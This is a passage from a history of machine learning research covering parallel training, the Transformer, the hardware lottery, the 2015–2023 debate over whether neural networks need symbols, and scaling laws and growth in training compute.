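If 95 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6. Twenty processors would give 10.3, so the other 980 less than double the speed. The speed-up can't exceed 20, however many processors are added. To get a 500-fold speed-up from 1,000 processors, 99.9 per cent of the work has to be parallel.

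The formula assumes a job of fixed size. When the network grows, the parallel part of the work usually grows faster than the rest, so extra processors give a larger speed-up. Coates and colleagues, using up to 64 GPUs, found that extra cards did little to speed up their small networks but sped up their largest a lot. Raina and colleagues' speed-ups had also increased with the size of the network. Parallel hardware therefore gives researchers a reason to build large networks, whether or not large networks learn better.

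### How large a batch is worth using

Even with fast connections between processors, data parallelism speeds up training only to a point. Adding processors means using larger batches, which save little time beyond the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues define this as the size at which training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples, and they explain what determines it.

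It depends on how much the gradients from single examples differ. The more they differ, the more examples it takes to average out the noise. The turning point is roughly where the noise left in the average is as large as the signal. In its simplest version, the noise scale is

B_noise = (total variance of the gradient between examples) / (squared length of the average gradient).

One step with a batch of size B then makes a fraction 1 / (1 + B_noise/B) of the most progress any single step could make. If the noise scale, B_noise, is 1,000, a batch of 100 achieves 9 per cent of the maximum, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50 per cent and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91 per cent. Going from 100 to 1,000 gives 5.5 times the progress per step for ten times the examples, which is reasonable when speed is the priority. The next tenfold increase gives only 1.8 times the progress per step.

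McCandlish and colleagues derived this under assumptions they called unfounded, then tested it on eight tasks. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That batch size ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game moments for a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. The noise scale also rose during training. As the loss falls, the changes computed from different examples become less alike, so larger batches become useful. The noise scale depended on network size mainly because larger networks reached lower losses. Better models can therefore use more processors, which helps explain why ever larger runs remained practical.

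### Recurrent networks have to wait

Processors can work on different sentences in a batch at the same time. The network's design determines whether they can also share the work on a single sentence.

The leading language networks before 2017 were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. It calculates each state from the current token and the previous state, so it can't process token 100 until it has processed the 99 before it, however many processors are available. Training then goes through the same steps in reverse to calculate the gradients. If each step preserves 90 per cent of the signal, less than 0.003 per cent is left after 100 tokens, so the network hardly learns from distant words. The LSTM, the most widely used recurrent design, reduces this fading but still has to process tokens in order.

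*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed the need to process tokens one after another during training. Every token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, then takes a weighted average of the values. No token's result in a layer depends on another token's result in the same layer, so a GPU can compute the whole layer as a few large matrix multiplications.

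A network learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so the Transformer uses a mask that sets the attention weights of all later tokens to zero. The whole text is available during training, so the network can predict every token at once. When it generates new text, it still has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. The layers also have to run in order, so the number of sequential steps needed to process a text in training depends on the number of layers and no longer on the length of the text.

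Vaswani and colleagues compared recurrent and attention layers on a sequence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers. A recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d² operations in n sequential steps, while an attention layer takes on the order of n² × d in a number of steps that doesn't grow with n. With d = 512 and a 50-token sentence, that is about 13 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for attention. At 512 tokens they are equal, and at 4,096 tokens attention needs eight times as many. These counts leave out constant factors and the rest of the network. For long texts, the Transformer's advantage comes from arithmetic that many cores can do at once and from the short path between distant words, not from doing less arithmetic in this step.

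Vaswani and colleagues tested their design on translation. BLEU scores measure overlap with human translations, and higher is better. GNMT was Google's recurrent translation system, and ConvS2S was Facebook's convolutional one. An ensemble combines several trained networks.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
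| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base Transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat every earlier result on English-to-German translation, including that of an ensemble trained with about 55 times as much computation. On English-to-French translation, it lost to GNMT and ConvS2S, and only the big Transformer, which trained for three and a half days, beat them.

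Vaswani and colleagues estimated the arithmetic used in training by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by the speed each type of GPU can sustain. A network that left its GPUs half idle would therefore appear to need twice the arithmetic, so the table mixes arithmetic saved with time saved. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of removing recurrence, since ConvS2S had already done that. The gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer comes from a more controlled comparison with the LSTM.

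### Buying time with data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from its own experience by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in an Atari game. DeepMind's first Atari system stored its past experience and trained on random samples from it, because successive moments in a game are so alike that learning from them in order is unstable. In 2016 DeepMind published A3C, which doesn't need this store. Many workers play their own copies of the game on the cores of one ordinary machine, and each updates a shared network without waiting for the rest. The workers are in different parts of the game at any moment, so their updates are varied enough to keep training stable. A3C learns from each stretch of play once and then discards it, which trades some data efficiency for speed.

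In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained networks without backpropagation. Each worker adds random noise to the network's parameters, tests the altered network on the task and records its score. The method then shifts the parameters towards noise that produced high scores and away from noise that produced low ones.

This is a crude way to find a direction, but it needs very little communication. Each worker has the random seeds from which the others generate their noise, so it can reconstruct their alterations. A worker therefore sends only its score, a single number, whereas under an ordinary method it would send a million numbers for a million-parameter network. With 1,440 workers, the program learned in under ten minutes to make a simulated human figure walk.

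Salimans and colleagues' method needed between 3 and 10 times as much data as A3C to match its final performance on most Atari games. It used about a third as much computation per piece of data, because it had no backpropagation and no second network estimating future rewards. Its one-hour training runs used about as much computation as A3C's published one-day runs, and performed better on 23 games and worse on 28.

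That trade-off works well in a simulator, where more experience requires only more computation, but it would work badly for learning from a fixed supply of human text. Salimans and colleagues also acknowledged that this kind of random search would seem to get worse as the number of parameters grows. They answered that the difficulty of the problem matters, and that extra parameters don't necessarily increase it.

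### The hardware lottery

If an idea's success depends this much on how well it divides among processors, the available hardware influences which ideas look good. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Most of their components existed by the late 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to large matrix multiplications, and the field waited about two decades for GPUs, which were originally developed for games.

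She applies the argument to symbolic AI as well. Its rules were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn, while neural networks were awkward to write in either. Several of the special parallel computers of the 1980s and early 1990s were also better suited to logic programming. The available tools may therefore explain part of symbolic AI's long dominance and part of its decline. GPUs are good at doing the same simple operation on thousands of numbers, but much worse at a search in which each step depends on the last result. That dependence had already left many of Deep Blue's chips idle.

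As Hooker acknowledges, the size of the effect is hard to estimate because nobody can rerun the 1990s with GPUs. She also exaggerates the contrast by saying that Coates and colleagues used four GPUs, when they used 12, four in each of three machines. Her best evidence is capsule networks, a more recent alternative that people did try. They were designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, and they run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips, because they use operations that the chips' designers hadn't planned for. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to Transformers, for which companies now design hardware, and gives text diffusion models as an example of a rival that could lose out.

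The term "lottery" understates researchers' influence. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that they can help shape hardware design, partly by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet and so creating a market for them. They can also design algorithms for the chips they have. Vaswani and colleagues considered two ways of comparing queries with keys that take a similar amount of work in theory, and chose the one that runs as plain matrix multiplication. It did worse than the other when the queries and keys were long lists of numbers, so they added a scaling factor to fix this.

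FlashAttention is a later and more deliberate example. Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which reduced the arithmetic but often saved no time. Dao and colleagues instead reduced traffic to the GPU's main memory by working in blocks that fit in a smaller memory about ten times as fast.

Each weight in the average depends on all the scores, but the average can still be computed in blocks by keeping running totals of the weighted values and the unscaled weights. Suppose the first block has values of 10 and 20 with unscaled weights of 2 and 6. The weighted sum is 140 and the total weight is 8. A second block, with a value of 5 and a weight of 8, adds 40 to the weighted sum and 8 to the total weight. The average is 180/16 = 11.25, exactly what a single pass would give. The real method also tracks the largest score to prevent overflow.

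With this change, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, up to three times as fast as a common implementation. The memory attention needs now grew in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, which made longer texts practical. But the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. Beyond about a thousand tokens, some approximate methods were faster.

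### Architecture research as removing obstacles

The AI researcher Beren Millidge generalised from such cases in a blog post, *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). He argued that the main purpose of new architectures is to remove obstacles to scaling, and that slightly lowering the loss at a fixed size matters less. Recurrent networks had two such obstacles, a hidden state of fixed size and a signal that faded over time, and attention removed both. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, removed a similar obstacle to adding layers. Without them, the signal fades or explodes from layer to layer, as it does from token to token in a recurrent network. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Millidge puts the largest at about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest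 dense models.

Millidge gives the example of attention scores, which tend to grow during the training of large models until training becomes unstable. Rescaling the queries and keys prevents this, but it makes hardly any difference to the loss in small models, so a researcher who tested it only there would discard it. Millidge thinks most obstacles are like this, minor inefficiencies at first that get worse as the model grows. If he is right, the gains from fixing them would increase with scale.

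He also describes how recurrence came back. State-space models keep a running state and update it with a rule of the form "multiply by a, then add b". Two such updates in a row are equivalent to one, because multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, is the same as multiplying by a₁a₂ and adding a₂b₁ + b₂. A GPU can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. Older recurrent networks can't do this because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step. The new models still have a fixed-size state, which can't hold everything in a long text, so developers mostly combine them with attention.

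In a companion post, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge lists five things that scaling needs: an objective that keeps rewarding better predictions, rich enough data, a suitable architecture, a stable training method, and the infrastructure to run it all on many processors. If any of these is missing, making a network bigger helps less than expected, which would explain why the field took so long to discover scaling. Coates and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter network fits this account well, because they had the processors and a lot of data but something else limited their results.

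Millidge warns that much of the companion post is based on "vibes" and practical experience, and he acknowledges that some architecture research is trial and error. Neither post measures how much of the research fits his description. The description is also fairly loose, since almost any improvement can count as removing an obstacle once we know it worked. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite his argument to explain why the model improvements they measured look small.

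If Millidge is even roughly right, the usual way of dividing credit between compute and algorithms overlooks how well an algorithm runs in parallel. Suppose two methods need the same number of operations to reach any given loss, so that the compute-equivalent gain of one over the other is 1, but one is 95 per cent parallel and the other completely parallel. If each runs on 1,000 processors for a month, the second gets through 51 times as much training, by Amdahl's formula. The usual accounting would attribute all the resulting progress to compute, even though only the algorithms differed. On a single processor, however, the completely parallel method would have had no advantage.

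Whether scale or algorithms drove progress from 2009 to 2017 is mostly a bad question, because much of the algorithmic work made scale possible. The question is still reasonable for smaller choices. A laboratory with a working method and a fixed budget can test whether ten times the compute would help more than a better training procedure.

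## The case that neural networks need symbols, 2015–2023

The networks that graphics processors made practical needed far more examples than people do. AlexNet had about 1,200 photographs of each category to learn from, while a child may need to see only one or two giraffes. Some cognitive scientists, who study how people think and learn, concluded that the networks lacked something that symbolic AI had. Their argument has three premises:

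- People learn new concepts from a few examples and recombine what they know in new ways.
- The neural networks of the time did neither.
- Explicit symbols, with rules for combining them, would supply both abilities.

The critics usually concluded that AI needs symbols. To show this, they also had to rule out other ways of getting these abilities, and much of the dispute between 2015 and 2023 was about whether neural networks could develop them without symbols.

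### Marcus and the number 15

The psychologist Gary Marcus was the most persistent critic of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten concerns, starting with how much data it needs. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, you can work out at once whether you have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from a definition like this and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.

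Marcus traced many of the problems to networks' inability to extrapolate beyond their training examples, though they could interpolate between them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers that weren't in the training data, but they turned 15 into 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit was always trained to be off, and it stayed off for 15. A line of code that returns its input works for any number. The training data didn't settle which answer was right, because "copy the number but end it in 0" also fits every even number. But Marcus's point was that people generalise by copying the whole number, which his networks never did.

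He didn't want to abandon deep learning. He proposed hybrids, in which networks handle perception and symbolic systems handle inference and abstraction.

### Two hours of Frostbite

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues compared people with DeepMind's first Atari system on *Frostbite*, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, the system scored less than 10 per cent as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. A later version reached 96 per cent of the professional's score. Another improved version reached 83 per cent with full training but scored little better than random play after two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, practised for no more than 20 minutes, and scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single games,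 compared with the professional's average of 4,335.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since a person comes to *Frostbite* after years of dealing with objects, goals and other games, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point, because machines should also bring rich prior knowledge to new tasks. They wanted machines to build causal models of the world, have some intuitive physics and psychology, form concepts by combining parts, and get better at learning as they gain experience. But they accepted that future networks might learn some of this structure from related tasks. Their position is therefore weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that AI needs symbols.

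### From argument to prediction

Marcus argued against relying on scale in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He pointed out that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not comprehension, and that they are observed regularities that might not last. He thought larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice, the model continued, "drink it. You are now dead."

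The essay gives four reasons for preferring hybrid systems. Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, networks struggled even with arithmetic, symbolic systems do many kinds of computation more reliably than networks, and people can't easily see why a network gave a particular answer.

These arguments yield predictions that researchers could check:

- A symbolic learner should match people at learning from one example, and a network with the same background should do worse.
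- A network should fail when it has to apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar word, even if it does well on a random sample of sentences.
- These failures should persist, however large the network or its training set, until somebody adds symbols.

### Learning a letter from one drawing

The best evidence for the first prediction came from handwriting. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In the paper's main test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guesses are wrong 95 per cent of the time.

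Their system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the small pen movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Running it with slight random variations produces new examples of the character. To learn a character from one image, BPL searches for the programs most likely to have produced that image. It then adjusts them to fit a second image and calculates how probable that image would be if it showed the same character.

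BPL made errors on 3.3 per cent of trials, and people on 4.5 per cent. The error rate was 13.5 per cent for a convolutional network and 8.0 per cent for a network designed for this kind of comparison. When Lake and colleagues restricted BPL to a single stroke per character, so that it could no longer combine parts, its error rate rose to 14.0 per cent. This supports their claim that building concepts out of parts matters. BPL could also draw new examples, and judges who tried to tell these from human ones were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

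The comparison slightly favored BPL. All the systems first learned from 30 other alphabets, but BPL also had recordings of the pen strokes, while the networks had only the finished images. BPL's designers had also built in the fact that characters consist of strokes.

In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum found that most of neural networks' apparent progress came from easier versions of the test. Some researchers had asked their networks to tell apart characters from different alphabets, or had added rotated characters as extra training classes. A leading method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent on an easier version and 13.7 per cent on the original. Some networks could both recognise a character and draw new examples of it, but no new system attempted all five original tasks, which also included splitting a character into strokes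 and inventing new characters.

A neural network passed the original classification test soon afterwards. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes a convolutional network followed by attention layers that compare parts of one image with parts of another. The model does not use strokes, programs or search.

| Learner | Error with 30 background alphabets | Error with 5 |
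|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% |
| Attention network with rotated characters added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

The attention network got every answer right when Polis and Ilin added the constraint that each of the 20 characters matched exactly one test image, which makes the task easier.

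A network trained on 30 alphabets no longer needed symbols to beat people at recognising characters. With five alphabets, it still did much worse than BPL unless its designers added rotated copies of the characters as new classes. Lake and colleagues object to adding classes because most people know only one or a few alphabets, which is a reasonable objection if the aim is to model people. But rotating images requires no new drawings, and it brought the network's error close to BPL's, so for this task it provided most of the benefit of representing strokes explicitly.

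### "Jump twice"

The second prediction is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's old argument about systematic thought. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested it with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example:

*jump opposite left after walk around left*

In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "after" means that the second half comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, four times, which makes eight actions. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, which brings the total to eleven. Someone who knows the rules can do the same with any verb.

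Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then common in translation. When they trained the networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8 per cent right. Another network, trained on 4 per cent of the commands, still got about 93 per cent right.

They then held out commands more deliberately. In one test, the networks trained on commands needing up to 22 actions and had to carry out commands needing 24 to 48. The best got 20.8 per cent right. In another, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The best network then got 1.2 per cent right on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump around left".

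The same test with "turn left" as the isolated command gave 90.3 per cent. A left turn is also part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of practice producing it in context. With "jump", networks trained on 8 different commands containing the word got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and those trained on 32 got 88.4 per cent. The networks generalised gradually as they saw more examples, whereas someone who grasps the rule for "twice" needs to learn only what the new verb means. Lake and Baroni suggested that this might partly explain why networks need so much training data. In a small translation experiment, a network that had learned "I am daxy" correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing "daxy".

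*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had already conceded that a network which sees "jump" only in isolation may have too little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Their follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new combinations of familiar words and found that networks generalised considerably, but still not systematically.

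Changes to the networks helped too. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that a network with separate pathways for word order and word meaning did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on recurrent ones, according to a summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their mistakes showed no pattern suggesting they had mastered a rule. So by 2019 it was clear that networks did fail on SCAN, but how badly they failed depended a lot on their design.

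### A program that writes its own vocabulary

BPL depends on what its designers knew about drawing, which recalls the old complaint that people have to write a symbolic system's knowledge. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) described a system that learns much of its own knowledge. It receives a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as jumbled lists of numbers and the same lists sorted, and searches for a program that turns each input into its output.

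DreamCoder repeats three steps. First it searches for programs that solve its training tasks, using a neural network to decide which to try first. Then it looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and adds a piece to its library as a new function if that reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Finally it writes random programs with the enlarged library and trains the network to predict each program from its inputs and outputs.

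On 109 tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a library of around 20 operations. One finds the nth largest number in a list, using simpler functions that it had learned earlier. With this function, a program that sorts a list takes five calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Using only the functions DreamCoder started with, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

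Adding functions can shrink the search if it makes the program shorter. The number of possible programs is roughly the number of available functions raised to the power of the program's length. With 10 functions and 32 steps, there are 10^32 possible programs. Adding 20 functions gives each step more options, but if the program then needs only five steps, there are 30^5 possibilities, or about 24 million.

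DreamCoder stores and uses its knowledge in symbolic form, and it learned most of that knowledge, although people chose the tasks and the starting functions. It shows that a symbolic learner can build new concepts out of old ones and learn each task from a few examples. The sorting estimate compares DreamCoder with blind search rather than with a neural network trained on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether a network would need symbols to do as well. Lists of numbers are also much tidier than photographs or conversation.

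### AlphaGo without the human games

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. DeepMind had trained its network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through games against itself. In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games. AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random, as did its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi.

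During their training, the tree search, guided by the network, usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. After the games, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the next search better.

DeepMind described this as learning without human examples or guidance, "starting *tabula rasa*" (from a blank slate). Marcus called such claims overstated in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and argued that AI should pay more attention to innate structure. AlphaZero had some, because its programmers supplied the board, the rules, the conditions for winning and the tree search. In his 2022 essay, Marcus counted AlphaGo as a successful hybrid, arguing that neither search nor deep learning alone would have been enough for Go. In DeepMind's own tests, the network played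 much worse without the search, which supports his view.

Researchers who credit learning and computation interpret the same history differently. DeepMind removed human knowledge of Go strategy, and the program got stronger. The remaining search contained no Go strategy and also worked for chess. Richard Sutton counts search, along with learning, as a general method that improves with more computation. The search also became simpler between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the symbolic part.

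I find these readings compatible. AlphaZero was a hybrid, and it improved mainly because its network learned from more and better games.

AlphaZero is a poor example of symbols reducing the need for data, though, because it needed millions of games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The explicit rules let the program generate as many games as its computers had time for. Even the rules were partly dispensable. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of each game to search with, but it kept the tree search.

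Marcus had a clearer case in *NetHack*, a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon each time. According to his essay, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 in a 2021 competition. He thought the networks did badly because they couldn't rely on having seen similar situations in training. No entry came close to finishing the game, however, and the winning program relied on rules its developers had written only for *NetHack*, which is a common limitation of symbolic programs.

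### Bengio's answer

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, debated Marcus in Montreal in December 2019. He accepted much of Marcus's criticism, agreeing that networks coped badly with situations unlike their training data. He wanted networks to reason deliberately, which he called "System 2" after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. But he expected to achieve this within deep learning, through attention, more modular networks and training on changing tasks, and he opposed simply attaching classical symbolic programs to networks.

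Marcus, too, used Kahneman's distinction in an interview with Communications of the ACM, comparing language models to System 1 and classical AI to System 2. He and Bengio therefore wanted similar abilities but disagreed about how to build them. Some of the disagreement was about terminology, because Bengio defined deep learning broadly enough to include most of what he wanted to add.

### Training a network to be systematic

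The strongest evidence for Bengio's side came from Lake and Baroni, who had created SCAN. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they took a small standard Transformer, with 1.4 million parameters, and changed only how they trained it. They used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Each of the 100,000 training problems had its own randomly generated rules. The network saw some examples and had to answer new questions. It could do well across all the problems only by working out each problem's rules from its examples.

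They tested people and the network on the same invented language. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" is three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. After 14 examples, 25 people gave the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent.

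The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The best of their trained networks got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of some words in each practice problem, so the network had to work out what "jump" meant from the examples in that problem. It got 0.22 per cent of new commands with "jump" wrong, while the same kind of Transformer without this training got 99.27 per cent wrong. But the network with the training failed on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than any it had trained on. Lake and Baroni concluded that this kind of training, called meta-learning, works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, but won't by itself enable a standard network to solve problems unlike them.

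The network had no explicit symbolic component, which critics had said it would need. As a defender of symbols can point out, the rules did come in through the training, since people wrote the program that generated the practice problems. Lake and Baroni admit that children don't learn this way.

### How the predictions turned out

The prediction about learning from one example held in 2015 but later partly failed. Networks trained on 30 alphabets overtook both people and BPL at recognising characters, but BPL kept a large lead over networks trained on only five alphabets without added rotations.

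As predicted, the standard recurrent networks of 2017 failed to apply a familiar rule to a new word. The stronger claim was that networks would keep failing until somebody added symbols, but in 2023 a network did this without them. The claim had not been refuted for longer sequences, which the 2023 network handled no better than its predecessors.

Several of Marcus's more specific judgements also failed. He had written that deep learning lacked a way to learn from verbal definitions, but in 2020 GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after being given its definition. GPT-3 had first been trained on 300 billion tokens, so his complaint that deep learning needs too much data still held. He had also written that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but large language models now answer such questions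 easily. In 2018 he proposed an eighth-grade science test as one of his challenges. By 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo program was correctly answering more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on such a test, largely because it used neural language models.

Other claims by Marcus were too imprecise to be proved wrong. Nine of the ten concerns in his 2018 paper begin "Deep learning thus far", so they describe the field at the time more than they predict its future. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. His 2022 essay said that deep learning might already be reaching the limits of scaling. A year later GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3 on tests of reasoning and common sense, although OpenAI didn't disclose how much of the improvement came from scale.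 Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human abilities. That claim is harder to refute, because any system that falls short counts in its favour.

The word "symbol" causes a similar problem. Marcus remarked in 2022 that embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words, look a lot like symbols. If they are symbols, every language model already has them. He answered that the test is whether a system also processes its symbols by algebra-like rules that work for any value. Some systems are still hard to classify, such as Lake and Baroni's network, which applies the rule for "twice" to a new verb almost without error even though nobody wrote that rule into it.

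## Scaling laws and the large training runs, 2017–2022

Critics who complained that neural networks needed too much data rarely measured how much a network gains from having more. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, measured this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers cut large datasets into random subsets, starting at around a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling at each step. For each subset they searched for the network size that did best on separate test data. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

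In all four areas the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^b.

Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For translation, b was about −0.128, so doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.128, or 0.915, and halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. Across the four areas, b ranged from −0.07 to −0.35. Theorists had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, at which halving the error would take four times or twice as much data, respectively.

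The power law breaks down at both ends. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data, its error should level off at a minimum that no amount of training can remove. The error levels off sooner if the network's size is fixed, so networks have to grow along with the data, though more slowly.

In Baidu's results, better network designs lowered the error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged. If that were always true, a better design would have the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor at every scale. The Transformer later proved to be an exception, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that Baidu's results also gave no way to predict how well a particular model would do.

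### Counting AlexNet's arithmetic twice

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated that training compute rose 300,000-fold between those two systems. The compute behind well-known results had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and every 3.4 months after that.

OpenAI used two methods and, where possible, checked one against the other. The first counts operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image, or 1.5 billion operations, and training triples that because it also works backwards through the network. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which took just under 5 × 10^17 operations. The second method estimates the total from the hardware and the training time. AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. If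 the cards ran at a third of their top speed, they did about 5 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters next to a factor of 300,000.

The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI picked results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the largest runs rather than typical important ones. OpenAI estimated that the original Transformer took only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet.

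OpenAI attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more helped little because data parallelism had diminishing returns. Very large batches and methods such as AlphaGo Zero's self-play then made it useful to run more chips in parallel, so some of the growth in compute came from better algorithms.

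More recent figures show slower growth than a doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a billion times AlexNet's total, an average increase of just under fivefold a year over 13 years.

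Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48 per cent of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips, depending on how many leading models it includes. Longer training runs have contributed about a third since 2018, and faster chips most of the rest. But Epoch AI thinks that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and that on current trends, training runs for the leading models will reach that length around 2027.

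### The Bitter Lesson

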